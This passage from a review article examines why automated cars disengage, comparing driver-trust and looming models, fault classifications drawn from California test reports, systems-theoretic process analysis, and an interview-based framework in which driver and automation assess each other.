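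This does not mean that the drivers would have been better off leaving the system on. They tended to take over when a gap was already closing, and Wang and Zhou cannot tell what the automation would have done next. In the eight-second example, time to collision keeps falling until the car is slowing by more than about 0.6 metres per second squared relative to the vehicle ahead. Braking takes time to build, so a driver who has only just touched the pedal may not have reached that rate. A conflict counted as resolved when the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or the time to collision returned to its earlier level, which took a median of about 2.1 seconds.

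### Looming and the decision to brake

Gao and Lee's model represents the automation's capability as a number and does not specify what the operator looks at to judge it. Wang and Zhou propose looming as a measurable cue for a car following another. They define it as the closing speed divided by the distance, or the inverse of time to collision. A car closing at 5 metres per second has a looming value of 0.125 per second at 40 metres and 0.25 per second at 20 metres.

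They first worked out how drivers brake in response to looming, using 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They fitted a standard car-following equation, which for a closing gap comes to:

deceleration = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Speeds are in metres per second, distances are in metres, and the response follows the cue after about a third of a second. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with the 40-metre gap above, the equation gives a deceleration of roughly 1.9 metres per second squared. Doubling the looming value at the same speed and distance doubles the braking. Wang and Zhou tested the equation on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. When they supplied the actual movements of the vehicle ahead, the typical error in the predicted gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres.

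They then applied the equation to the period before the takeover, when the automation was still driving. For each moment, they started from the situation one second earlier and calculated what the looming value would be if a typical human had been braking. If the actual value was higher, they called the difference "excess looming". This excess grows when a human would have started to brake and the automation has not.

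In 1,887 episodes of closing on another vehicle, each increase of 0.01 per second in excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second, after adjusting for speed, looming itself and other factors. With a 40-metre gap, that increase corresponds to closing 0.4 metres per second faster than the model driver would. Drivers seem to take over partly because the car isn't braking as they would, a more specific explanation than "low trust".

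Adding excess looming only slightly improved the model's ability to tell moments before a disengagement from other moments, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and Zhou do not show that it predicts better than a flexible statistical model of the car's recent movements. They also base their account of normal human braking on people who had just taken over, who may brake harder than they normally would.

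The short time scale also makes it harder to treat every disengagement as a decision. In decision field theory, the threshold depends on the time available, so a person in a hurry decides on less evidence. Gao and Lee held the threshold constant because their plant operators had no time limit. A driver closing fast on a lorry has very little time, but could still be making a quick decision. However, the driver in the roadworks who grips the wheel in fright may not have compared anything, and neither equation includes a passenger's gasp.

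### The automation as part of the environment

In all of these models, the operator is the only decision-maker. Gao and Lee treat the automation's capability as part of the "context" of the decision, an external condition that the operator estimates. Wang and Zhou's model does not represent the automation's reasoning either. They reviewed 323 events in which a car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead, and in 97 of them the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. In their account, the driver sees only that the gap is shrinking, whether a sensor failed, the software lost track of the vehicle or the recording was incomplete.

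Critics can object that a car's automation is not like the wind, because it responds to the driver and can switch itself off. Some traffic-jam assistants, for example, switch off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for too long. A driver who trusts the system completely is more likely to let go of the wheel. In Gao and Lee's equations, high trust keeps the automation on, but here it leads to a disengagement.

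The reply is that the models are meant to predict what people do, and people act on what they perceive. A driver can brake without knowing why the car is late to do so, and a researcher can predict the driver's response without knowing the reason. This is a fair defence of the models as accounts of driver-initiated disengagements, although so far they describe existing data better than they predict new cases. The defence is weaker when the automation's behaviour depends on the driver's. To predict when the traffic-jam assistant will switch off, a researcher has to model the driver's trust, how that trust affects what the driver does with their hands, and the rule the software follows in response.

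## The view that a disengagement reveals a fault in the automation or in the system around it

Engineers who test automated cars usually treat a disengagement as a sign that some part of the automation fell short. They want to know which part to repair, whereas Gao and Lee could treat the automation's capability as a single number. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) calls disengagements "safety-critical failures". *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances* (Boggs, 2019) treats them as near-miss crashes, because the operator makes a crash less likely by regaining control.

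Automated driving software usually works in stages, and engineers try to trace each disengagement to one of them. Localization estimates the car's position, and perception detects the lanes, signals and objects around it. Prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. An error at one stage can cause a bad result at the next. If perception misses a parked van, planning may choose a path through it, even though the planning software works as designed.

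### Fault classifications from California's test reports

Much of this work relies on the annual reports that California required from companies testing automated cars on public roads. The companies described the cause of each disengagement in their own words. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the first reports into automatic disengagements, in which the system detects a failure and alerts the driver, and manual ones, in which drivers take over of their own accord. They also grouped the causes the companies gave. Favarò and colleagues used reports from 2014 to 2017 to analyse triggers, contributory factors and the average distance driven before a failure. They found the data fragmented and the regulations lacking in several respects.

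Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, used software to match phrases in each disengagement description to a list of fault tags. A report that the car "didn't see the lead vehicle" counted as a perception fault, while a "watchdog error", an alarm that a program has stopped responding, counted as a computer fault. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, used a statistical model to relate who or what initiated a disengagement to its cause, its location and the maturity of the system.

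| Study | Period | Miles | Disengagements | Categories | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Sept 2014 – Nov 2015 | 460,097 | 2,896 (as counted by Banerjee and colleagues) | System failure, driver-initiated, road infrastructure, other road users, construction zones, weather | System failure was the most common cause |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Sept 2014 – Nov 2016 | 1,116,605 | 5,328 | Machine learning (perception, or planning and control), computing system, unknown | Machine learning accounted for 64% |
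| Boggs and colleagues | Sept 2014 – Nov 2018 | 3,669,472 | 159,840 | Perception, planning, control, hardware and software, environment and other road users, operator takeover | The system was less likely to be the initiator on streets than on motorways |

The two larger studies based their conclusions about causes on only some of these disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues' breakdown of causes covers Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, which reported 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements. It also lists Tesla, which they set aside because nearly all its causes were unknown. Weighting the four companies' results by how many disengagements each reported gives 64%, so the headline figure appears to describe just over a quarter of the disengagements.

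Boggs and colleagues analysed 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of their total. Two companies had supplied about 147,000 of the excluded events, according to Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. These companies had labelled every human-initiated disengagement "operator takeover", which left no variation to analyse. Planning problems accounted for 35% of the events analysed, hardware and software problems for 26% and perception problems for 21%.

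### How the choice of categories affects the results

The category "operator takeover" identifies who acted but not what was wrong. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, applied the same six categories to 39,273 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and found that operator takeover was the largest, at 39%. Khan and colleagues classified 14,778 disengagements from 2022 and 2023 without such a category. Drivers had initiated 86% of them, yet Khan and colleagues attributed about 99% of those with a known cause to some part of the automation, most often prediction (24%) and planning (21%). A takeover assigned to the operator under the first scheme may therefore count as a prediction fault under the second.

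The ranking also changed sharply between 2022 and 2023. Planning fell from 30% of reports to 9%, while prediction rose from 19% to 30%. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and the share of its reports that cited prediction rose from 25% to 60%. This rise may reflect changes in Apple's software or in its wording. Khan and colleagues found that test drivers wrote their descriptions from prompts that the companies supplied, and that some of these prompts changed between the two years. Companies also reused phrases so often that the 8,216 reports for 2022 contained only 238 distinct descriptions.

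Analysing the same reports with a different method can give different results. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used software to group the 2023 reports by similarity, and about 54% of them fell into a cluster labelled as deviations from safety protocols. That cluster mixed problems with hardware, maps, prediction and planning, so an engineer could learn little from the label about what to fix.

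The classifications also differ on where the automation ends and the outside world begins. If a test car disengaged because it lost track of faded lane markings in roadworks, each would probably classify the cause as follows.

| Classification | Probable category |
|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Construction zone or road infrastructure |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Perception fault |
| Boggs and colleagues | Environment and other road users |
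| Khan and colleagues | Perception fault or a factor outside the automation |

When a car disengages on a road with faded markings, calling the cause a perception fault implies that the car should have handled them, while calling it an environmental problem implies that the road was at fault, or at least that nobody could expect the car to handle them. The choice depends on what the designers promised, which disengagement reports do not usually include.

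Khan and colleagues' data stop at the 2023 reports. Test cars covered about 4.5 million miles in the following reporting year, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, according to a California DMV announcement (2026). The ranking of causes changed so much between 2022 and 2023 that the causes in these newer reports could be quite different.

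### Faults, limitations and complete logs

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) separates faults, such as a crashed program or a broken sensor, from "insufficiencies", in which the software runs as written but misjudges the road, for example by wrongly predicting where a cyclist is going. According to Khan and colleagues' summary of the 2021 California reports, insufficiencies caused 69% of disengagements and faults caused 14%. The cause was unclear in 9%. In the remaining 8%, the system had switched itself off correctly and without creating a hazard, so these disengagements are hard to describe as failures of any kind.

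Short descriptions often cannot show where an error began. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a badly planned route, which could come from the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data. An investigator would need the car's internal logs to tell which.

For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) ran a Volkswagen van on Autoware, an open-source driving system, over four days in September 2025. The route covered town streets, rural roads and motorway. The van made 26 trips and drove itself for 236 km, and a safety driver or remote operator took over 30 times. An annotator reviewed the recordings and attributed 12 of the takeovers to perception, eight to planning, six to over-cautious drivers, three to hardware and one to localization.

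Results like these are the main argument for the engineering account, because engineers can use them to identify what to repair. In eight of the perception failures, the software lost an object it had been tracking. In one case, the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van accelerated toward it. Six planning failures left the van stuck behind stationary vehicles, because the software could not distinguish parked cars from a queue at a traffic light. In the other two planning failures, another vehicle hid the danger, and the planner had no way to allow for traffic that the sensors could not yet detect.

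The logs also showed a weakness that an ordinary accuracy score would not. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but the four failures occurred within 26 short trips. In three of the failures, the software had misread a red light as green or off.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

A search for the faulty component can miss dangers that arise from interactions between working components. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that stopped before a right turn, then crept forward so that its sensors could detect crossing traffic. The driver behind thought the car was completing its turn, moved forward too and hit it. Both actions were reasonable, but together they caused the crash. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless attributed the crash to the perception software's failure to interpret the traffic in time.

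Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for unsafe control instead of broken parts. It has four main steps:

1. Analysts name the outcomes to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, such as a car leaving its lane beside a work crew.
2. They draw the control structure. A controller is any person, organization or device that tries to keep a process within safe limits. It issues control actions, such as "brake", and receives feedback about their effects.
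3. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They ask why a controller might act this way. Every controller relies on a process model, meaning its picture of the thing it controls. For a driver, this is a mental model of what the car is doing. The model may be wrong because feedback was missing, late or misleading. The model may also be right and the decision rule bad, or the action may fail to take effect.

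Analysts can do all this before a car has been driven. Khan and colleagues describe a study that used STPA together with a more traditional method to identify 42 vehicle-level hazards for a generic Level 4 robotaxi, including some that arise during transfers of control.

### The roadworks as a control problem

Banerjee and colleagues' control structure diagram includes the driver, other drivers and the parts of the car. For the roadworks case, it makes sense to add the manufacturer and the road authority, since both made decisions that affected what happened beside the cones. The entries below are plausible guesses about this imaginary case.

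| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Process model | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Steers within the lane | Camera images of the markings | The remaining fragments show the edge of the lane | Steers toward the cones |
| Driver | Supervises, corrects or switches off | The road, the dashboard, the feel of the wheel | The car is still following the lane | Corrects late, then grips too hard |
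| Manufacturer | Sets the override threshold and the conditions for use | Test results, logs, complaints | A strong force means that the driver wants full control | Sets a rule that ends the steering when the driver only wants to steady it |
| Road authority | Marks and signs the temporary lane | Site inspections, crash reports | Drivers can follow the cones | Leaves the old markings to fade without temporary ones |

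All four could make these mistakes without any component breaking. The camera could work perfectly, and the switch-off rule could operate as its designers intended.

The feedback column suggests some repairs that a component code would not. The manufacturer's log records "driver takeover" but not the drift before it. The road authority may receive no information about disengagements. If 50 cars a day disengaged at the same cones and none of them crashed, the site would look safe in the authority's records. One repair is a display that shows the driver when the car is losing the markings, which would help at every site. Another is to add temporary markings at this site, which would help every car that passes through it.

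In this analysis the disengagement is also a control action, and it can itself be unsafe. The driver in the example was still pushing against the system when it switched off. Without that resistance, the same push could have turned the wheel further than the driver intended, perhaps taking the car into the next lane. An engineer who treats the disengagement only as a symptom of the faded markings could easily overlook this risk.

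However, STPA is weak at explaining particular events. It identifies ways in which control could have become unsafe, but not which of them occurred or how likely each one was. The analysts also choose where the system ends. If they included the contractor who painted the lines or the regulator who approved the car, they would probably find an unsafe control action for each. STPA can therefore find a flaw behind almost any disengagement, which is useful to designers, but it cannot show that the flaw caused the disengagement.

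### The human as a back-up

The human tends to have a small role in fault classifications. Banerjee and colleagues describe manual disengagements as "cautionary" and automatic ones as signs of a limitation in the car's design. Otherwise, the human appears mainly as a back-up component whose response time researchers measure.

Dixit and colleagues found an average reaction time of about 0.83 seconds in 652 system failures reported by Google and Mercedes-Benz. This is the time from the car's alert until the driver took manual control, so it excludes any time the driver needed to notice a problem without an alert. Test drivers are also trained and paid to stay attentive. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar average of 0.85 seconds across more companies, though one Volkswagen entry listed a reaction time of nearly four hours, which they suspected was a mistake.

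Dixit and colleagues found that in months with more automatic disengagements per mile, drivers also took over more often by choice, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers concluded that failures had reduced the drivers' trust. That is plausible, but poor software or a difficult route would increase both kinds of disengagement even if trust stayed the same.

A driver can react quickly and still take over badly. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) put 40 people in a simulator whose automation switched off before an S-shaped curve. The car left its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. Half did not notice the warning icon, although there was also a sound. The car drifted up to 3 feet from the centre of the lane on average at 55 miles per hour, and up to 6.5 feet at 65 miles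 per hour. Favaro and colleagues suggest a lower speed limit for cars that rely on a human back-up, a typical engineering solution that accepts the driver's limits and changes the system around them.

### What a precautionary takeover reveals

Critics of the engineering account point out that companies write the descriptions from which researchers infer the faults. In another of Banerjee and colleagues' cases, a Waymo prototype had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over and braked, and a car behind hit the prototype. Banerjee and colleagues note that the log could give the cause as "recklessly behaving road user", which blames somebody outside the car, or "incorrect behavior prediction", which blames the software. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which had to create its own categories from the companies' descriptions, attributed none of 41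 disengagements involved in crashes to perception, hardware or software. Because the descriptions are so flexible, that result may reflect how the companies worded them as much as how the cars performed.

Critics also argue that a precautionary takeover may not reveal a fault. Khan and colleagues note that companies tell test drivers to disengage when in doubt. A driver who waits for proof of a fault may wait too long. In the six takeovers that Seegert and colleagues describe as over-cautious, the van was driving safely and legally. Five of these happened as the van approached objects that its sensors had already detected.

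Simulating what the car would have done next can help separate necessary takeovers from needless ones. Google did this for 69 manual disengagements in the first California reports. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 would have ended in a collision, and the other 56 involved safety problems such as failing to yield to pedestrians. This is good evidence that a driver's decision to take over can expose a fault in the software. It does not show how often that happens, because Google reported only the manual takeovers it considered necessary for safety, which probably excluded those that revealed no fault. Khan and colleagues report that Google's successor, Waymo, likewise leaves out takeovers in which its simulations show no harm.

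Defenders of the engineering account can reply that even a needless takeover reveals a fault, though perhaps not in the driving software. Seegert and colleagues blame the six needless takeovers they identified partly on the van's failure to show the driver how confident it was. In STPA's terms, poor feedback gave the driver a wrong process model. This extension of the account is reasonable, but it requires evidence of what the driver believed. Seegert and colleagues' annotator worked only from recordings, and they recommend that future studies also interview the drivers. The logs could show that the van had detected a parked car, but not whether the driver knew this.

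## The view that two agents judge each other

While a driver monitors the car's driving, the car's sensors check whether the driver is paying attention, and either check can lead to a disengagement. In Nordhoff's framework, the human operator and the automation each assess the other's performance and their own ability to cope with the present environment, and either may switch the automation off as a result. If the driver switches it back on, the experience affects later assessments by both. The trust models cover only the driver's side of this process, while most fault classifications concentrate on the car's side.

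### What each party assesses

The driver's half of the framework resembles the trust models, but Nordhoff also includes the driver's mood, the demands of the trip and the reactions of other people.

For the car, "assessing" means that software compares sensor readings with preset limits. A driver-facing camera or the force on the steering wheel indicates whether the driver is attentive. The outward-facing cameras indicate whether the system can detect its surroundings well enough to drive.

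The two sets of assessments can agree or conflict, which gives four combinations. These follow from Nordhoff's framework, though Nordhoff does not present them in a table.

| | Car's checks find no problem | Car's checks find a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver is satisfied with the car** | Automation stays on | System switches off, perhaps to the driver's surprise |
| **Driver doubts the car** | Driver switches off | Either may act first |

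Tesla drivers described all three kinds of disengagement to Nordhoff. One driver was on an empty motorway at night when the car suddenly signalled the driver to take over and began to slow down, for no reason the driver could see. Another took over when the car began an unnecessary lane change as a motorcycle approached quickly from behind. A third said the car starts "chirping" in heavy rain, when water covers the cameras, and that after one or two warnings they turn the system off until the storm passes.

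Nordhoff suggests that automation should have accurate trust in both the human and itself, and should disengage when it is less reliable than the human. This is the trust and self-confidence rule applied to a machine. Existing systems do not always follow it. When one driver forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or on the phone, the system switched off and stayed unavailable until the car was parked. Under Nordhoff's rule, it should probably have stayed on, since a distracted driver is a poor replacement. The switch-off makes more sense as a penalty that encourages the driver to pay attention next time.

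A later Tesla procedure fits the rule better. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, prolonged inattention triggers escalating warnings and then a "Take Over Immediately" sequence. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows itself to a stop.

### Who took part in the interviews

The framework comes from interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system for motorways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which extended automated driving to other roads. Both required constant supervision. Nordhoff recruited the drivers through Tesla owners' forums and social media sites such as Discord and Reddit, and interviewed them over Zoom. The respondents were 42 years old on average. Most were men (91%) and used both systems (82%), and 30% were engineers.

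*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail about the same interviews, which took place between February and June 2022 and lasted 78 minutes on average. The respondents had used Autopilot for about 27 months on average and FSD Beta for about eight. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to selected people, such as presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with high safety scores.

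The framework is based on answers to two interview questions, one about whether and why drivers disengage each system and one about when the systems disengage themselves. Nordhoff began with the categories that Boggs and colleagues had used for California's test reports, such as perception and planning problems, and added new ones for answers that did not fit. To be included, a subcategory had to come up in the answers of at least five respondents.

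In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) presented an earlier version as a "triadic model" and called the human and the automation "equivalent agents" because either can start a disengagement. The 2024 article drops both phrases and adds the feedback loop and a count for each subcategory.

### The five categories

The 2024 framework has 35 subcategories in five categories. The numbers in brackets below are Nordhoff's counts from a word search of the transcripts, and the last column gives each category's total.

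| Category | Subcategories | Highest counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's states | 5 | Frustration and stress (17), enjoyment of driving (17) | 57 |
| Operator's perception of the automation | 17 | "Other turning situations" (186), anticipated failure (138) | 516 |
| Operator's perception of other people | 3 | Passenger discomfort (28), other drivers' recklessness (14) | 54 |
| Automation's perception of the operator | 3 | Complacency (19), wrong amount of steering force (10) | 37 |
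| Automation incapability in the environment | 7 | Objects and events (149), merging lanes and slip roads (87) | 495 |

**The operator's states** include moods and practical constraints. One driver turned Autopilot off at traffic lights to accelerate harder, and another did not bother with FSD Beta on a quick drive to buy a sandwich. Several avoided FSD Beta when tired because supervising it took so much effort. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, by contrast, few drivers said that they disengage when sleepy. Tired drivers may switch off only the systems that are demanding to supervise.

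**The operator's perception of the automation** covers behavior ranging from steering to navigation. One driver's arm was on the armrest when the car swerved hard enough to bend their wrist, and they later found nothing on the dashcam recording to explain it. Another's car kept trying to enter a bus lane on the way to work. Drivers also took over before the car had done anything wrong, because they expected it to fail. Nordhoff acknowledges that some of these disengagements may have been unnecessary.

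Drivers in the "unnatural behaviour" subcategory take over even though the car may be safe. One thought the car would probably get through a corner but took over anyway, because "it doesn't drive like me". Nordhoff and De Winter also had a subcategory for braking and acceleration, which is not in the 2024 framework. One driver in that subcategory was fairly sure the car would stop behind slowing traffic, but usually braked first because the car stops later than they would.

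**The automation's perception of the operator** can lead to a disengagement when the driver seems inattentive, drives too fast or applies the wrong force to the wheel. To show that they are attentive, drivers must push the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect, but if they push too hard, the system treats it as a takeover. One driver described nudging the wheel too much on a curve after the system prompted them to apply force, and finding themselves halfway round with no Autopilot.

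**Automation incapability in the environment** includes bad weather, sharp bends, missing lane markings, junctions and heavy traffic. Snow may cover the cameras until the system disables itself, or the driver may switch it off beforehand. In heavy traffic, only drivers initiated the disengagements, so "incapability" means that the driver believed the car could not handle the conditions.

The boundaries between categories are not always clear. Nordhoff lists "false positives" under the operator's perception of the automation, but they are errors in the automation's perception of the operator, because the car switches off although the driver is supervising it. Nordhoff also classifies sudden "phantom" braking as a cause of automation-initiated disengagements, but in the examples, the cars braked hard and the drivers reacted by avoiding the system. One driver stopped using it for about a month,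 which is closer to disuse.

### What the counts measure

To produce the counts, Nordhoff removed very short words and common filler from the transcripts. Software then searched for a term for a reason, such as "rain", within ten words of a term for disengagement. Each pairing added one to the count.

The 149 matches for objects and events are mentions, not separate disengagements or people, so a driver who mentioned potholes six times could add six to the count. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues had analysed the same interviews differently, counting each respondent at most once per subcategory.

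A word search can also produce false matches. "I never turn it off in the rain" contains both a reason and a disengagement term, even though the driver is denying that rain makes them disengage. The top count, 186 for "other turning situations", may be inflated because drivers use "turn" both for going round a corner and for switching the system off.

Other counts are almost certainly too low. Embarrassment, unfamiliar routes and driving into the wrong lane have two matches each, and running red lights or stop signs has three, although Nordhoff required five respondents for each subcategory. Nordhoff probably applied that rule when reading the transcripts, whereas the counts come from the software's search. Nordhoff and De Winter quote five different people on embarrassment, but the search could miss someone who described feeling foolish without using the word "embarrassed" close to "disengage".

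The counts are a reasonable guide to which topics came up often, but not to how often each reason leads to a disengagement.

### Passengers, other drivers and embarrassment

The framework's main contribution is the role it gives to other people. Earlier models concentrated on the driver and the automation. Nordhoff found that drivers also disengage the automation because of how a passenger or someone outside the car reacts, or how they expect that person to react.

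Drivers often mentioned their spouses. One driver's wife told him to get the divorce papers if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again. Other drivers kept the system off when their families were in the car, to spare them the beeping and sudden corrections. Drivers also worried about annoying whoever was behind them. One said they disengaged mostly out of concern for how the car's movements would make other drivers feel.

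Embarrassment, one of these causes, does not require any distrust of the car's safety. One driver saw a woman with a dog standing at a corner and switched FSD Beta off. The driver thought that the car would probably not hit them but might make a stupid-looking turn, and that the woman would blame the driver for it. This driver could be highly confident that the car would avoid a collision and still disengage, so a model that compares trust with self-confidence would have to define "capability" to include not making the driver look foolish.

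These disengagements depend on the driver's guess about what somebody else is thinking. Psychologists call the ability to make such guesses theory of mind. Nordhoff and De Winter included it in their model. In a later article, Nordhoff left its role to future research, which seems sensible because neither study checked whether the other people were actually annoyed.

In a later study, *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) found similar concerns in interviews with 35 US drivers, 18 of them women. They recruited the drivers through an agency and required more than six months' experience with supervised automation, but not a Tesla. One driver took over at four-way stops to avoid upsetting people while the car hesitated. Another said that switching off the automation had less to do with safety than with the worry that other drivers would think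 "I'm driving that way".

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also found a reason for disengaging that Nordhoff's categories do not include. Some drivers preferred to drive themselves because they would be responsible for any harm, legally and in their own conscience. One driver conceded that the car could see more but still wanted to be cautious, because an accident would be the driver's fault. As with embarrassment, a driver may disengage for this reason without thinking the car drives badly.

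Passengers can feel uncomfortable, but they can also help the driver. One of Nordhoff's respondents avoided an object in the road only because their fiancé pointed it out. A researcher quoted in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that passengers distracted drivers in automated cars but also helped them during takeovers. Nordhoff's category for other people includes passengers' discomfort but not their warnings, although the two can sound similar to the driver.

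### How re-engagement changes later assessments

In the feedback loop, a driver who has disengaged the automation later switches it back on, and this influences how both the driver and the automation assess the situation from then on. Nordhoff does not specify how large the influence is or how long it lasts, but the interviews contain many examples of drivers being affected.

One driver tests each software update on the same stretches of road. If the car does something bad there a few times, the driver stops using that version and tries again with the next one. Another driver remembers the junctions where the car hesitated and prepares to take over there next time. A third turns Autopilot off before one motorway bend, where the map data are wrong, and back on afterwards.

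In Gao and Lee's model, a bad experience lowers the driver's trust in the automation as a whole. These drivers had learned something more specific, about a particular bend or software version. A single trust score cannot represent a driver who relies on the car everywhere except at one bend.

There is less evidence for the car's side of the loop, and it consists mainly of penalties, which drivers call "Autopilot jail". One driver accelerated past a truck, exceeded the system's speed limit and could not use Autopilot again until the car had stopped and restarted. Another had collected two of the five "strikes" that the system allowed for apparent inattention. A strike makes a later decision depend on the driver's past behaviour, but it follows a warning or disengagement by the car, whereas Nordhoff's loop begins when the driver disengages the system. None of the examples show the software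 changing its assessment because a driver had taken over and then switched it back on.

### The car in the roadworks

The framework has a place for nearly everything that happens in the roadworks example.

| Event | Category | Probable subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| The lane markings fade | Automation incapability in the environment | Non-standard roads |
| The car drifts toward the cones | Operator's perception of the automation | Anticipated failure |
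| The passenger gasps | Operator's perception of other people | Passenger discomfort |
| The driver's grip crosses the force threshold | Automation's perception of the operator | Wrong amount of steering force |

The car gave no warning, so its own checks had apparently found no problem, but the driver may already have had doubts. The framework allows for both a deliberate takeover and a startled grip, but provides no way to tell which occurred or how much the gasp mattered compared with the drift.

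Real drivers describe similar scenes. One of Nordhoff's respondents turns the system off where the lane markings disappear, because the car treats the road as one very wide lane and tries to centre itself in it. A participant in Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios' study took over when the car started driving into a construction area marked by a cone. Another participant's car kept following the painted lines when cones directed traffic elsewhere, so the driver used the turn signal to disengage the steering assistance. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns owners that they may need to intervene in construction zones.

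Unlike the other accounts, the feedback loop includes how one drive affects the next. Suppose the road crew repaints the markings overnight. The next day, the driver remembers the cones and switches the system off before reaching that spot. The log now contains a second disengagement at the same place, but this time the car has done nothing wrong and the road is fine. An engineer would find no fault in the second recording, because the driver was reacting to the previous day's drive.

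### How well the evidence supports the framework

Nordhoff did not check whether respondents had identified the real reasons for their disengagements. This matters less for embarrassment, which drivers can report better than anybody else, than for disengagements by the automation. All the evidence for the automation's side of the framework comes from drivers, who can only guess why the software switched off. The subcategory of "random disengagements" consists of cases that drivers could not explain, though something in the software presumably triggered each one. The automation's perception of the operator also accounts for only 37 of the 1,159 word matches, about 3%.

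Records from the cars could fill this gap. Tesla reports 513 million lane changes with FSD (Supervised), the successor to FSD Beta, in North America. In 2.5% of them, or about 13 million, the driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the preceding seven seconds. Tesla presents the low percentage as evidence that drivers were attentive, but the figure excludes any inattention that the sensors missed. Tesla has also asked European regulators to let the system start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state. A car could then begin a lane change just after warning the driver to pay attention. The driver-monitoring system could still end the automation, but until then it would not restrict what the automation did.

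The interviews also lack a comparison group. Nordhoff asked why drivers disengage, but not about similar occasions when they left the system on. Drivers who switch the system off in heavy traffic may still leave it on in heavy traffic nine times out of ten. Wang and Zhou avoided this problem by comparing approaches to a vehicle ahead that ended in a disengagement with approaches from the same drives in which the automation stayed on. They found that drivers disengage more often when the car brakes less than a typical human driver would. This is good evidence for the "unnatural behaviour" subcategory because it does not depend on what drivers remember. But their recordings have video only of the road ahead, so they could not show whether a passenger was nervous.

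The sample may also be unrepresentative, because early adopters who join online forums may enjoy testing a system's limits more than most owners do, and Tesla had already selected many of them for careful driving. The results may also depend on Tesla's design. According to Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Ford and Nissan systems at the time kept lane-centring on while the driver steered within the lane, whereas Tesla and General Motors systems did not. Accidental disengagements from steering force should therefore be much rarer in a Ford. Tesla's monitoring has changed too. The respondents mostly described having to nudge the wheel, while Tesla's current manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a cabin camera that monitors attentiveness.

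A more basic weakness is that the framework has no weights or equations. Nordhoff describes the categories as predictor variables and disengagement as the outcome, but does not estimate how much any category raises the chance of disengagement. With 35 possible reasons and no weights, the framework fits almost any disengagement after the fact. For now, it is best read as a list of what a predictive model would have to include.

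Later work has not tested the framework as a whole. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* uses the same 103 interviews to examine whether drivers have meaningful control over their cars, so it cannot independently confirm the framework. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios used new interviews, but their nine themes concern the driving task, the human and the environment. None covers the automation's assessment of the driver, so their study supports the human half of the framework but does not test the other half.

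According to release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, Tesla now asks drivers to select a reason on the screen after they take over. These answers may be better data than interviews conducted months later, because researchers with access to them could compare them with the car's records from the same moment. The answers would still be limited to the menu's options, so drivers who take over because a passenger is unhappy will choose something else if that reason isn't listed.

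### Two predictions

One of the framework's testable predictions is that drivers should disengage more often per automated mile when they have a passenger or when another driver is following closely, if the road and the car's behaviour are the same.

A raw count of disengagements could give the wrong answer, because many drivers do not switch the system on with family in the car. Suppose a driver covers 100 miles alone, all automated, and disengages ten times. With a passenger, the same driver covers another 100 miles but uses the automation for only 20 of them and disengages four times. The count falls from ten to four, but the rate doubles from one per ten automated miles to one per five.

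A cleaner test would be a simulator experiment that randomly assigns drivers to travel alone or with a passenger, has some of the passengers stay silent, and shows every driver the same automated drive. If drivers with silent passengers disengage more often than those travelling alone, then anticipated discomfort is affecting their decisions, not just useful warnings from the passenger.

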